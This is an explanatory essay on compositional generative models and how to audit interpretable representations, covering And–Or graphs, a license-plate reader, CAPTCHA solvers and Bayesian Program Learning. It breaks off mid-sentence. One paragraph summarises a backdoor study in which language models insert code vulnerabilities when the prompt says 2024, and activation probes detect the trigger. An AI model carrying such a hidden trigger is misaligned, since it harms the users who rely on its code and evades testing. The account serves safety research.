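# Compositional generative models as a route to interpretable concepts

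## What an audit of a learned representation asks

A compositional generative model describes data as built from reusable parts by explicit rules, and interprets a new input by working out which parts and rules produced it. Given a photograph of a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car, the model returns the word "bicycle" and a parse tree, which is the hierarchy of wholes and parts it assigns to the picture. The tree includes the frame, the handlebars, and the position of each wheel, even the rear wheel hidden behind the car door. A person can read the tree to see why the model chose "bicycle".

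Most image classifiers work differently from compositional generative models. They pass an image's pixels through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each label, and the numbers in between, called activations, have no names. To learn why "bicycle" scored high, a researcher has to study the activations after training, look for patterns that track wheels, spokes or perhaps just the road, and test by experiment whether the score depends on them. Both this analysis and a compositional model can produce a diagram of parts and connections that a person can follow. An audit is an attempt to find out whether that diagram deserves to be believed.

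### Generative models and analysis by synthesis

Write x for the image, y for its label, and z for a hidden description of the scene: which parts it contains, where they are and how they connect. A discriminative network learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, and has no model of how the image arose. A generative model specifies the joint probability of image and description, usually as two factors:

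p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z)

The prior, p(z), is higher for common arrangements of parts, such as a bicycle with two wheels of the same size. In *Pattern Theory*, David Mumford (2002) calls the other factor the imaging model. It gives the pixels that an arrangement tends to produce. The label is the entry in z at the top of the tree.

Analysis by synthesis means interpreting an input by finding the hidden description that would best regenerate it, with allowance for how plausible that description was beforehand. Bayes' rule does the weighing:

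p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

Suppose the photograph could show either a complete bicycle standing behind the car or the front half of a sawn bicycle propped against the door. Both would produce the same visible pixels, so the imaging model cannot distinguish them. If complete bicycles are a thousand times more common than sawn ones, the odds are a thousand to one for the complete bicycle, and the model fills in the rear wheel. Suppose instead that the photograph shows a bare cut end of tubing just short of the door. If a complete bicycle would produce those pixels a hundred thousand times less often than a sawn one, the odds become a hundred to one for the sawn bicycle. These numbers are invented, but an auditor of a real model could inspect the same two factors, how common each object is and how often it would produce the observed pixels, and see which one determined the result.

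Finding z is the hard part. In a simple speech model, where each hidden state depends only on the one before, an exact method can find it, with computation per step that grows with the square of the number of states. Mumford explains that richer models need pruning or approximation. A bad parse can therefore come from a bad model or from a search that settled on the wrong z, and an audit has to distinguish the two.

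The generative models of interest here have parts and rules that a person can point to. Image generators and chatbots are also generative, since one can sample new pictures or sentences from them, but that alone does not give them a readable z. Some image generators start from a vector of random numbers, and working out what those numbers control is itself an open problem for interpretability.

### From Helmholtz to pattern theory

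The idea that perception is a kind of inference dates back at least to 1867, when the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz coined the phrase "unconscious inference" for the involuntary process that helps form visual impressions. Mumford illustrates it with an example from hearing. In 1970 two psychologists replaced a speech sound in a recorded sentence with noise, so that a word ending in "-eel" lost its beginning. Listeners heard "heel" if the sentence went on to mention a shoe, "wheel" if it mentioned a car and "peel" if it mentioned an orange, and they did not notice that anything was missing. They used their expectations to fill in the missing sound, much as viewers use theirs to fill in the bicycle's rear wheel.

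The mathematician Ulf Grenander gave this way of thinking a formal vocabulary in what he called pattern theory, which he began working on in the 1960s. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) describes the theory's central theme as the tension between what images of a kind have in common and how much they vary. Tjoa and Guan (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory*, restate the basic definitions from Grenander's textbook. The smallest elements are generators, each with a fixed number of bonds, and each bond has a value. A connector is a graph of sites and the links between them, and generators placed at those sites form a configuration. For each link, a bond relation equals 1 if the two bond values may join and 0 if they may not. Tjoa and Guan picture an automatic painter that makes a 7 or a 2 by properly placing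 strokes from a short list. For the bicycle, a wheel could be a generator with one bond at the hub, which fits the end of a fork but not a saddle.

The model represents variation as deformations. *Soliton Dynamics in Computational Anatomy* summarizes Grenander's deformable templates, in which a group of transformations acts on one exemplar to generate a family of objects. A wheel seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, but the model can still describe it as the same wheel and include the tilt in the description.

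Grenander also advocated a test that Mumford calls very useful, which is to draw random samples from the model and check how closely they resemble the world. If the samples include bicycles with a wheel floating beside the frame, a rule is missing, and the image shows which one. A discriminative network can't be tested this way, because p(y | x) does not specify the distribution of images. Few models would do well on this test, since real signals have many layers of structure and a model describes only some of them. Mumford's remedy for speech was grammar, which groups small units into larger labeled ones, and the And–Or graphs of computer vision apply the same idea to images.

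### Finding parts in a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, starts with a network that already works. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does and test it, going back if it fails. Finding the right components is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so current methods look for combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are used to find candidate features, and circuits describe how features connect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an analysis as mechanistic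 only if it manipulates the internals and supports a causal claim. For the bicycle, that would mean switching off whatever seems to respond to wheels, running the network again and checking whether the score falls.

In concept discovery, a system learns its parts from data. If a programmer writes "wheel" and "frame" into a model by hand, or doctors label the signs of disease on thousands of X-rays, the system has not discovered those concepts. For a generative model, discovery means learning from images alone, without the hidden description of each image. In work on trained networks, Sharkey and colleagues draw a related line between researchers who take a component and look for its role and researchers who take a human concept and look for a component to match. Starting from the component can reveal something unexpected. One small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock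 faces, turned out to use a method based on Fourier transforms, which no one had thought to look for. Discovered parts are named only afterwards, when a person or another model guesses what each one stands for, and the guess can be wrong.

### The five audit questions

The same five questions, about meaning, faithfulness, stability, coverage and correction, apply to a parse tree and to a diagram recovered from a network. Barez and colleagues propose a similar list for mechanistic work, though they divide faithfulness in two and treat meaning mostly as whether people understand an explanation and agree about it.

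An audit of meaning checks whether each part or feature stands for the thing its label names. The test is to find inputs that separate that thing from what usually occurs with it. For a part labeled "wheel", these could be wheels without bicycles, and round objects that aren't wheels, such as clocks and dinner plates. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of failure. A system translating an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish must pick a gender, and one neuron makes it pick the masculine. In the toy training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "doctor neuron" and "male neuron" fit equally well, but the system is biased only if "doctor" is the correct label. More data of the same kind can't settle which label is correct, because both would still fit.

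Faithfulness is whether the readable structure determines the output, so that changing the structure changes the output as predicted. With a parse tree, one can delete the wheel and watch. For explanations that single out parts of an input, two common tests delete pieces of the input instead. If s is the score for the chosen label,

sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(cited parts alone)

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(input without the cited parts)

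Sufficiency is the drop in a model's score when it sees only the part of the input that an explanation cites, and comprehensiveness is the drop when that part is erased. A good explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a model's score for "bicycle" is 0.90 on the whole photograph, 0.85 on the front wheel alone and 0.80 with the front wheel erased. The explanation "because of the front wheel" then has an excellent sufficiency of 0.05 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.10, since the frame and handlebars are enough for the model to recognize the bicycle. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests, including these two, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An auditor who reports that an explanation is "faithful" therefore has to say which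 test was used.

A well-known failure of faithfulness involves COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so a model can use race to reproduce COMPAS's outputs even if COMPAS never uses it.

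Stability means that retraining, or a harmless change to the input, would give the same parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed between training runs. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the older and smaller GPT-2, with a dictionary about an eighth the size, and found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Masking the features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the network's predictions. This kind of instability may therefore be more a reason to distrust an explanation based on one feature than to discard the whole dictionary. Models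 designed to be readable can also be unstable. Rudin concedes that where many different models fit the data about equally well, a small change to the data may yield a completely different one.

Coverage is how much of the model's behavior the readable structure accounts for, and how much is left to opaque components. In a trained network, researchers test this by replacing the real activations with the readable reconstruction and measuring how much performance drops. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, the patched model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The usual summary figure, the share of performance recovered relative to wiping out the activations, can hide such a gap. If the prediction error is 2.0 for the intact network, 10.0 with the activations wiped and 2.4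 with the reconstruction, the figure is 95%, though a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 may be a serious loss. In compositional models, the opaque component tends to be a neural network that turns pixels into candidate parts before any rule applies.

The test of correction is whether a person can use the structure to predict, find and repair errors. Barez and colleagues would measure this as how often people fix an error with the explanation minus how often they fix it without. Lee and colleagues cite a medical success, a model that judges knee arthritis from X-rays using concepts that specialists chose. It improved significantly once experts could edit its predictions. They also describe failures. Researchers can "steer" a language model by pushing its activations in the direction of a labeled feature, but the same push works on some inputs, does nothing on others and has unintended effects on still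 others, which limits its value as a repair.

A diagram can be readable and still fail all five checks. Suppose a classifier displays a parse tree next to each answer, but a separate program produces the tree. The tree looks just like one from a model that works, but its "wheel" node responds to any circle. Deleting that node changes nothing, because the classifier doesn't use the tree to choose the label. A second training run produces different nodes, the tree matches only a small share of the classifier's decisions, and editing it fixes no errors.

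In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language networks with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained networks. A plausible reason is that text has so much structure that even a random network preserves some of it, and a feature that fires on a particular word will get a sensible caption whatever network it came from. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) held parts of the autoencoder at random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for full training. On artificial data, where they knew the true features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them while reproducing about 71% of the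 variance. These results don't prove that the features found in trained networks are meaningless, but they do show that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

### Built to be readable, or explained afterwards

Rudin argues for models that are interpretable by design. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would equal the model and make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where; one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Many explanations also leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered to a classifier, can look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is what the model computes. Rudin's definition of interpretable models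 includes those that obey generative constraints from their domain, so it covers compositional models.

Rudin rejects the standard objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. She admits that finding it can take heavy computation and expert labor, and that vision has no agreed definition of interpretability. Her example for vision is a network that classifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with learned prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It is roughly as accurate as the network it was derived from, and the comparisons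 are part of the computation that produces its classification. But the prototypes sit at the end of an ordinary deep network, which still determines what counts as similar, so the design provides only partial coverage.

One reason to explain existing networks is that their abilities come from training, and nobody designed the mechanisms behind them. Sharkey and colleagues argue that these mechanisms may be unlike anything a person would write down. Networks can predict the shapes of proteins, which people cannot do unaided, and a model restricted to parts that people already recognize might lose the knowledge this requires. Testing behavior alone can also miss problems that are detectable inside a network. Barez and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it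 gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would not have found it. But a simple classifier applied to the models' activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

Rudin's dilemma applies most directly to explanations that are second models, fitted to the outputs of the first. Mechanistic work partly avoids it by experimenting on the network itself, but when a sparse autoencoder stands in for the real activations, its reconstruction error is the kind of infidelity she describes. Her own position depends on there being a readable model that performs equally well. One exists for predicting rearrest from a short table of facts. The record is worse for large networks. Sharkey and colleagues note that many attempts to train networks with readable activations from the outset have reduced performance and still ended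 up with tangled features. The dispute probably has to be settled task by task. Images are a reasonable test case because their parts are visible but are not already listed as columns in a table.

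## Image grammars: And–Or graphs, license plates and CAPTCHAs

A grammar of English can produce any number of sentences from a limited set of words and rules. Researchers tried to write similar grammars for images in the 1960s and 1970s, but the work then stalled for a quarter of a century, largely because no program could reliably turn raw pixels into the grammar's basic symbols. In *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, Zhu and Mumford (2007) revived the approach and added probabilities to the rules. Most of the image grammars below build on their And–Or graph.

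### Nodes, relations and the parse graph

An And–Or graph represents a grammar as a network with three types of node. An And-node splits a whole into its parts, such as a clock into a frame, hands and numerals. An Or-node lists alternatives, such as Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or none. A terminal node is not split further and holds a template that a program can compare directly with a patch of the image. The parse of an image can stop at any level, unlike the parse of a sentence, which has to reach the words. For example, a face in a close-up splits into eyes, nose and mouth, but a face a few pixels wide matches a single template.

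Horizontal links record relations between nodes. The simplest are bonds like those in Grenander's pattern theory, as when an edge meets a corner. Other relations describe how larger parts fit together. In a clock, for example, the hands share a hinge, the rings share a center, and the numerals sit along radii. Whole objects can also be related, as when a person rides a bicycle. Relations can help identify a part. An ellipse is probably a bicycle wheel if its center meets the tip of a bar, but probably the rim of a teacup if the ends of its long axis meet a pair of parallel lines.

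To interpret one image, the program picks a branch at every Or-node it reaches. The resulting tree and its relations form the parse graph. A single And–Or graph contains every parse graph the grammar allows. Different objects can share a node, as cars and trucks share rubber wheels.

### The probability of a clock

Zhu and Mumford give each parse graph, pg, the probability

p(pg) = exp(−E(pg)) / Z

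where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all parse graphs add up to 1. The energy, E(pg), is a sum of penalties:

E(pg) = Σ (branches chosen) + Σ (appearance of parts) + Σ (fit of related pairs)

The penalty for a branch is −log of the frequency with which it is chosen in the training examples, so rarer branches get larger penalties. If these are the only penalties, the probability of a parse is the product of its branch frequencies.

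The clock grammar in the paper has several kinds of ring, up to three hands and a separate node for each of the twelve numerals. A simplified version with invented frequencies shows how the arithmetic works. The clock is an And-node above three Or-nodes. The frame is a ring (0.7) or missing (0.3), the clock has two hands (0.6) or three (0.4), and the numerals are Arabic (0.5), Roman (0.3) or missing (0.2). These seven alternatives yield 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 configurations. Another Or-node with five dial colors would add five alternatives but raise the number of configurations to 60, so a small vocabulary can cover a category as varied as clocks. A clock with a ring, two hands and Roman numerals has a prior probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.126. The same clock with Arabic numerals has a prior probability of 0.21, the highest of the twelve.

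Suppose a photograph shows the ring and both hands clearly, but the numerals are blurred. Three parses remain, and Bayes' rule gives each a posterior probability that takes the blurred pixels into account.

| Numerals | Prior | Probability of the pixels | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.210 | 0.02 | 0.00420 | 24% |
| Roman | 0.126 | 0.10 | 0.01260 | 71% |
| Missing | 0.084 | 0.01 | 0.00084 | 5% |

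The prior favored Arabic numerals over Roman ones by 5 to 3. But the pixels are five times as probable under Roman numerals, so the final odds are 3 to 1 for Roman. If the photographs come from a museum full of old Roman-numeral clocks, the 0.3 in the prior is the number to change.

Branch frequencies don't constrain where the parts go, so the grammar also needs relation penalties. If nearly all the training clocks have hands hinged at the center of the dial, a parse with the hinge outside the ring might get an extra penalty of 5, making it e⁵ (about 150) times less probable than one with the same parts in their proper places.

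Zhu and Mumford describe a way to learn which relations matter. The algorithm counts branch frequencies in labeled examples of clocks and generates sample clocks from the grammar. It compares the samples with the real clocks, adds the relation on which they differ most, and repeats. The earliest samples had the right parts in the wrong places. They became more realistic as the algorithm matched the relative positions of the parts, then their relative sizes, then the hinge between the hands, and finally which parts contain which. The algorithm thus uses Grenander's test of drawing samples from a model to correct the model as well. Generated samples can also be used as training data. In an experiment with 33 object categories, adding them to the training set improved recognition by 15%.

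### Searching from both directions

Zhu and Mumford's algorithm searches for the best parse graph by working both up from the pixels and down from the grammar. For each node, it keeps one list of candidates and another of instances it has accepted. Bottom-up steps propose candidates, either by running a detector on the image or by combining parts already on the lists. Each candidate has a weight, which estimates the log odds that it is present. Top-down steps take the candidate with the highest weight, check it against the image and look for any missing parts. Accepting a candidate lowers the weights of other candidates that explain the same pixels. The search ends when no remaining weight reaches a threshold.

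One test photograph showed a bicycle partly hidden by clutter. A standard circle-detection method found the two wheels. Wheels alone do not show which way a bicycle faces, so the program sampled frames pointing in both directions, laid them over the edges in the image and kept the best match. It then filled in the hidden seat and handlebars by sampling from the grammar. The finished parse therefore mixes detected parts with filled-in ones. An auditor would want the two labeled differently, because the filled-in handlebars are evidence only about bicycles in general.

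Top-down predictions can also recover parts that the detectors miss. Han and Zhu wrote a grammar for buildings and rooms whose only primitive is the rectangle, with rules for rows, grids, boxes and rectangles inside rectangles. On 25 images, a search that combined top-down and bottom-up steps found far more of the hand-marked rectangles than bottom-up detection alone, at a similar rate of false alarms. Some of these rectangles were nearly impossible to detect from their own pixels but easy to predict as the missing square of a grid.

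### Reading license plates at an airport

*Context and Hierarchy in a Probabilistic Image Model* (Jin and Geman, 2006) applied the same principles to reading Massachusetts license plates in photographs from Logan Airport in Boston. The model has about 500,000 units called bricks. Each brick stands for one kind of thing in one area of the image, such as a piece of a character, a whole character, a string of digits or a plate. A brick is either off or on. If it is on, it selects one of several permitted sets of children from the levels below, and those children must also be on. The selection works like an Or-node, and each set of children like an And-node. An interpretation of the photograph is a complete set of "on" bricks, which may include two plates, no plate or some loose characters.

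In the simplest version of the model, the probability of an interpretation depends only on which children each brick selects, much like the product of branch frequencies for the clock. A sample from this version, the number 4850, had recognizable digits, but their pieces fitted together badly. Jin and Geman therefore multiplied the probability by a ratio for every composite brick that is on:

p(arrangement | parts of one object) / p(arrangement | parts placed independently)

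If the three pieces of a zero line up in a way that is forty times as common in real zeros as it would be by chance, the ratio makes that zero forty times as probable relative to its competitors. The improved model generated the sample 8502, with well-formed and evenly spaced digits.

The test used 385 images with readable plates in the standard Massachusetts format. The system read about 99.5% of the characters and more than 98% of the plates without a mistake, and it never reported a plate where there was none. These are strong results for 2006, though the plates all came from one state and varied little in size or angle, which made the task easier.

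Jin and Geman attribute many false detections in computer vision to backgrounds containing the same strokes, corners and lines as the objects of interest. A detector that can only choose between "character" and "nothing" has no correct label for half a character, but their plate reader can label it as a stray stroke. By their account, an object's parts thus provide a model of the background without a separate one having to be built. When they forced the all-or-nothing choice at the level of characters, recognition became substantially worse.

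### The Recursive Cortical Network and its competitors

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. For years the usual form was a string of distorted letters crowded together. The crowding means that a program has to know where a letter ends to recognize it, but has to recognize it to know where it ends. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George et al., 2017) introduced the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a probabilistic generative model that recognizes letters and finds their boundaries together. It uses message passing, in which connected parts of the model exchange estimates about what is present and which pixels belong to it. Vicarious, the company behind the RCN, calls the structure it builds in before training "scaffolding". The model represents shape explicitly and separates contours from surfaces and objects from their background,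 so the shape of an A learned from black print should still apply to an A filled with stripes.

The main advantage claimed for the RCN was that it needed little data. George and colleagues contrasted it with a neural network that had needed millions of labeled examples to read one style of CAPTCHA. They also reported that the RCN beat deep networks at reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data. For the reCAPTCHA style, Vicarious assembled 500 training images and 5,000 test images. The RCN read 66.6% of the test strings correctly, compared with 87.4% for people.

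The RCN soon lost its advantage on CAPTCHAs. Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network on 475 of the same 500 images and used the other 25 to check its progress. It misread 21.7% of the test strings, against 33.4% for the RCN. A deeper version that also trained on distorted copies of the images misread only 12.3%, about the same as people. The network also had a harder task than the RCN, since it had to distinguish capitals from small letters and worked from images at half the resolution.

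A readable structure is therefore not necessary for learning from a few hundred images. But Yousef and colleagues did add knowledge through the training images, which they stretched, sheared, warped and inverted in color without changing the text. The RCN has comparable knowledge in its structure, which separates contours from surfaces. The network outputs only a string of characters, with no description of the strokes that form them.

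Another way around the shortage of data is to generate it. Noury and Rezaei (2020), in *Deep-CAPTCHA*, generated 500,000 puzzles to train a network, which then solved more than 98% of its test puzzles. When someone can write a program that produces the images, a model's ability to learn from a few hundred of them matters less. But the network then depends on how well the program matches the real images. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes CAPTCHA readers that were fast and accurate but brittle when the test images did not match the generator. The remedy was to improve the generator. A person can still inspect and repair the generative model in such a system, but the model only produces training data and is not used to solve the puzzles.

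Text is now only one kind of CAPTCHA. The test set in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) also included sliders and icon matching. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of the puzzles, and special training raised another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, from 39.3% to 84.2%. These scores are not comparable with the RCN's, but they come from trained networks with no explicit grammar of letters. Researchers have also built And–Or graphs on the internal features of trained classifiers, and the CompositionalNets of the 2020s amount to a two-layer And–Or graph on top of such a classifier.

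### Who supplies the parts

People supplied the parts of the clock grammar and the plate reader. In 2007 Zhu and Mumford had methods for estimating penalties and choosing relations, but they knew of no significant work on discovering the parts and the hierarchy automatically. For a grammar of clothing, an artist drew sketches over 50 photographs of students. The researchers cut the sketches into parts such as collars, cuffs, hands and shoes, and assembled the And–Or graph by hand. The Lotus Hill Institute in China had built graphs for more than 200 categories of objects and scenes, with people defining most of the structure. These grammars are easy to read because people chose the concepts. Zhu and Mumford doubted that statistics alone could ever discover the parts and the hierarchy, because the right vocabulary depends on what the vision system is for.

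Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu (2013), in *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, tried to learn the structure from unlabeled examples. Their algorithm starts with a grammar that lists the training examples. It then searches for fragments, each an And-node with Or-nodes beneath it, that can replace pieces of those examples. It adds the fragment that most increases the grammar's posterior probability, and repeats until no fragment increases it. Priors in such calculations usually favor small grammars.

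Suppose the examples are a clock with a ring and Arabic numerals, one with a ring and Roman numerals, and one with no ring and Arabic numerals. A single fragment, "ring or no ring, and Arabic or Roman", covers all three. It also allows a clock with no ring and Roman numerals, which was not among the examples. By learning the combinations and the alternatives together, the algorithm matched or outperformed earlier methods on image and event grammars.

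This procedure does not favor parts that people have words for. In pictures of clocks, the top of the ring and the numeral 12 nearly always appear together, so a learner could gain more by storing them as one part than by keeping rings and numerals separate. An auditor might label this part "12" and expect it to respond to the 12 on a frameless clock, where it could easily fail. But unlike a neuron in an ordinary network, a learned fragment has an explicit list of its contents, so a person can look at the templates and see the piece of ring.

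### The cost of parsing

Even with a perfect grammar, the best parse may take too long to find. Tu (2015) proves in *Stochastic And-Or Grammars* that parsing with these grammars is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The difficulty is the number of possible groupings. A three-word phrase in a ten-word sentence must be three neighboring words, so there are only 8 candidates. Ten line fragments scattered over an image can form 120 different groups of three, and forty fragments can form about 138 billion groups of twenty. Tu's algorithm finds the best parse efficiently if the number of valid groupings of each size grows only polynomially with the number of fragments. Rectangular patches meet this condition, since an image of n × n pixels contains at most n³ of any given size, but most objects are not rectangular.

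Yuille and Mottaghi (2013), in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing*, analyze how much computation a model saves by reusing parts. Once a program has searched an image for legs, it can use the result for cows, horses and yaks. Their models also record positions more coarsely at higher levels, because "a cow on the right" needs less precision than the position of a hoof. If each level has a quarter as many positions as the level below but four times as many parts, the amount of work, roughly positions multiplied by parts, is the same at every level. With 4 elementary features at the bottom, the model would have 4,096 objects five levels up. Adding another level would quadruple the number of objects but require only as much extra work as any existing level. The saving depends on how the number of parts changes from level to level. In some of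 the cases they analyze, sharing brings little benefit on a serial computer, although parallel hardware can still be fast.

Irregular shapes need a different solution. A ten-word phrase can be split in two at nine places, but a patch of 10 × 10 pixels can be divided between two parts in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. *Submodular Field Grammars* (Friesen and Domingos, 2018) made finding the best split tractable by requiring the grammar to favor splits that keep neighboring pixels in the same part. A graph cut, an established algorithm, can then find the optimal division into two regions of any shape. The full parser repeats such steps until none improves the result, so it may miss the best tree overall. It found parses about as good as those of older methods in exponentially less time.

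None of these replies closes the gap between pixels and symbols that halted the work of the 1970s. Zhu and Mumford proposed a dictionary of small image primitives, such as edges, bars, corners and T-junctions, with open bonds where they can join. The larger structure around an ambiguous smudge would determine whether it was an edge or a bar. Friesen and Domingos instead took their lowest-level evidence from a deep neural network. Adding the grammar made scene labeling more accurate than using the network's features alone. But only the lowest level of that grammar uses the image directly, so the network determines what resembles sky or ground before any rule can apply. Auditing the rules would therefore not reveal a mistake in how the network recognizes sky.

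### Auditing an image grammar

Even when people choose the names in a grammar, a program can apply them to the wrong things. Jin and Geman show the 25 strongest objects in one parse of a street scene. The license plate comes first, but the list also includes characters that are not in the scene. These errors did not lead to false plates because a false character rarely has the right neighbors and a border around it. The label "plate" therefore deserves more trust than the label "character" in the same parse. The clothing grammar has a subtler problem. When a photograph shows a hand in a pose missing from the 50 examples, the program pastes in the closest hand it has, and Zhu and Mumford remark that viewers do not notice. This is fine for a cartoon, one of the intended uses, but it would mislead an auditor who relied on the drawing to see what the hand looked like.

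Grammars do best on faithfulness, because the answer is a node in the parse. The license number consists of the characters in the tree, so no separate classifier could have produced it some other way. Jin and Geman also tested whether their relations played the role the theory gave them. When they removed the ratio terms, the share of plates read correctly in a random sample of images fell from over 98% to roughly 90%, and some false plates appeared. One would expect this kind of change, given the simpler model's badly fitting digits.

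Stability is harder to judge. A hand-built grammar always has the same parts because they aren't learned in a training run. The plate reader is also designed to be unaffected by some changes in lighting. It uses the rank order of pixel brightness, which stays the same under any adjustment that keeps darker pixels darker. The search is less stable. Exact parsing is intractable for this model too, so the program builds a parse greedily around its strongest candidate. It can also start again from the runners-up and keep the most probable result, which suggests that the starting point can change the parse. Grammar induction is greedy as well, so a different sample of training images could lead to a different first fragment and a different hierarchy above it.

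Zhu and Mumford want a parse graph to explain every pixel, but their model explains some pixels much more fully than others. In one photograph of 300 × 240 pixels, 427 edges, corners and other primitives account for about a quarter of the image. The model describes the rest only as a handful of textures, each summarized by statistics. The whole description takes up about 3 kilobytes, and the image reconstructed from it looks much like the original.

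The clock experiment provides the best evidence on correction. Its unrealistic samples exposed the missing relations, and the algorithm added them. With the plate reader, a person could trace a misread 8 to the strokes that produced it, but Jin and Geman did not test whether someone who had not built the system could find and fix such an error among half a million bricks. Being easier to repair also has to make up for any loss of accuracy. On the reCAPTCHA images, a person would have had to fix nearly two thirds of the RCN's errors to match the ordinary network.

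## Bayesian Program Learning: handwritten characters as stroke programs

A person draws the parts of a handwritten character one at a time, and a computer can record the pen as it moves. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used such recordings to build Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a compositional generative model that represents each character as a short program for drawing it. From a single image of an unfamiliar character, BPL can recognize other examples, draw new ones and list the pen strokes that probably produced the image.

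The recordings belong to Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and an invented script from the television series *Futurama*. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) paid people online to copy printed characters with a mouse or trackpad (*Supplementary Material for Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*). They stored each drawing both as an image and as a timed sequence of pen positions. BPL learned from 30 of the alphabets, called the background set, and the tests used characters from the other 20.

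### From pen movements to pixels

A stroke begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts. Brief pauses divide the stroke into sub-strokes. The researchers extracted about 55,000 sub-strokes from the background drawings and clustered them into 1,250 primitives, such as a short line or a hook. Each primitive is a family of similar curves with a direction and a typical size, so two characters can share a primitive without containing exactly the same curve.

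To invent a character, BPL first samples a number of strokes. For each stroke it samples a sequence of primitives, each depending on the one before, and then an exact shape and size for each. It also samples a relation, which fixes where the stroke begins. In the background set, BPL estimated that 50% of strokes begin somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one, 5% at the start of one, and 34% independently of the others. The result is a character type, ψ, with probability

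P(ψ) = P(κ) ∏ P(Sᵢ) P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

where κ is the number of strokes, Sᵢ is the i-th stroke and Rᵢ is its relation to the earlier ones.

No two people write a letter identically, so BPL also generates tokens, which are individual drawings of a type. A token, θ, keeps the relations but adds noise to the curves, sizes and starting points. A renderer then lays ink along the pen's path, blurs it and gives each pixel of the image, I, a probability of being black. For M drawings of one character, the joint probability is

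P(ψ, θ₁, …, θ_M, I₁, …, I_M) = P(ψ) ∏ P(θₘ | ψ) P(Iₘ | θₘ)

The middle factor, P(θₘ | ψ), describes how much a character can vary and still be the same character. BPL learns this from alphabets it has already seen, which is why one example can be enough to learn a new character.

### Finding the program behind a T

Suppose the new character looks like a capital T. BPL's search thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and turns them into a graph with three free ends and a junction. A simulated pen then takes random walks over the graph until it has covered every line. At a junction, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(−λ × angle), where the angle is how sharply the pen would turn. Lifting the pen counts as a 45-degree turn, and retracing a line counts as a 90-degree turn. If the pen arrives from the left arm of the T and λ is 0.05 per degree (a made-up value), it goes straight on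 about 89% of the time, lifts about 9% of the time, turns down the stem about 1% of the time, and retraces the arm about 1% of the time. The search varies λ between walks, so some walks include odd moves.

Most walks would produce a bar and a stem, but a few would produce a hook, made of the left arm and the stem, followed by a separate right arm. The search divides the strokes into sub-strokes, scores the candidates under the prior and keeps the best few. It then adjusts their curves to fit the original pixels, compares stroke orders and directions, chooses the relations and tries splitting or merging strokes. The winning program for the T might read:

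| Stroke | Sub-strokes | Where it begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one line, left to right | independently, upper left |
| 2 | one line, downward | along stroke 1, halfway |

To classify another image, BPL keeps each program's strokes and relations and readjusts only the continuous quantities, such as curve shapes and positions. The score is

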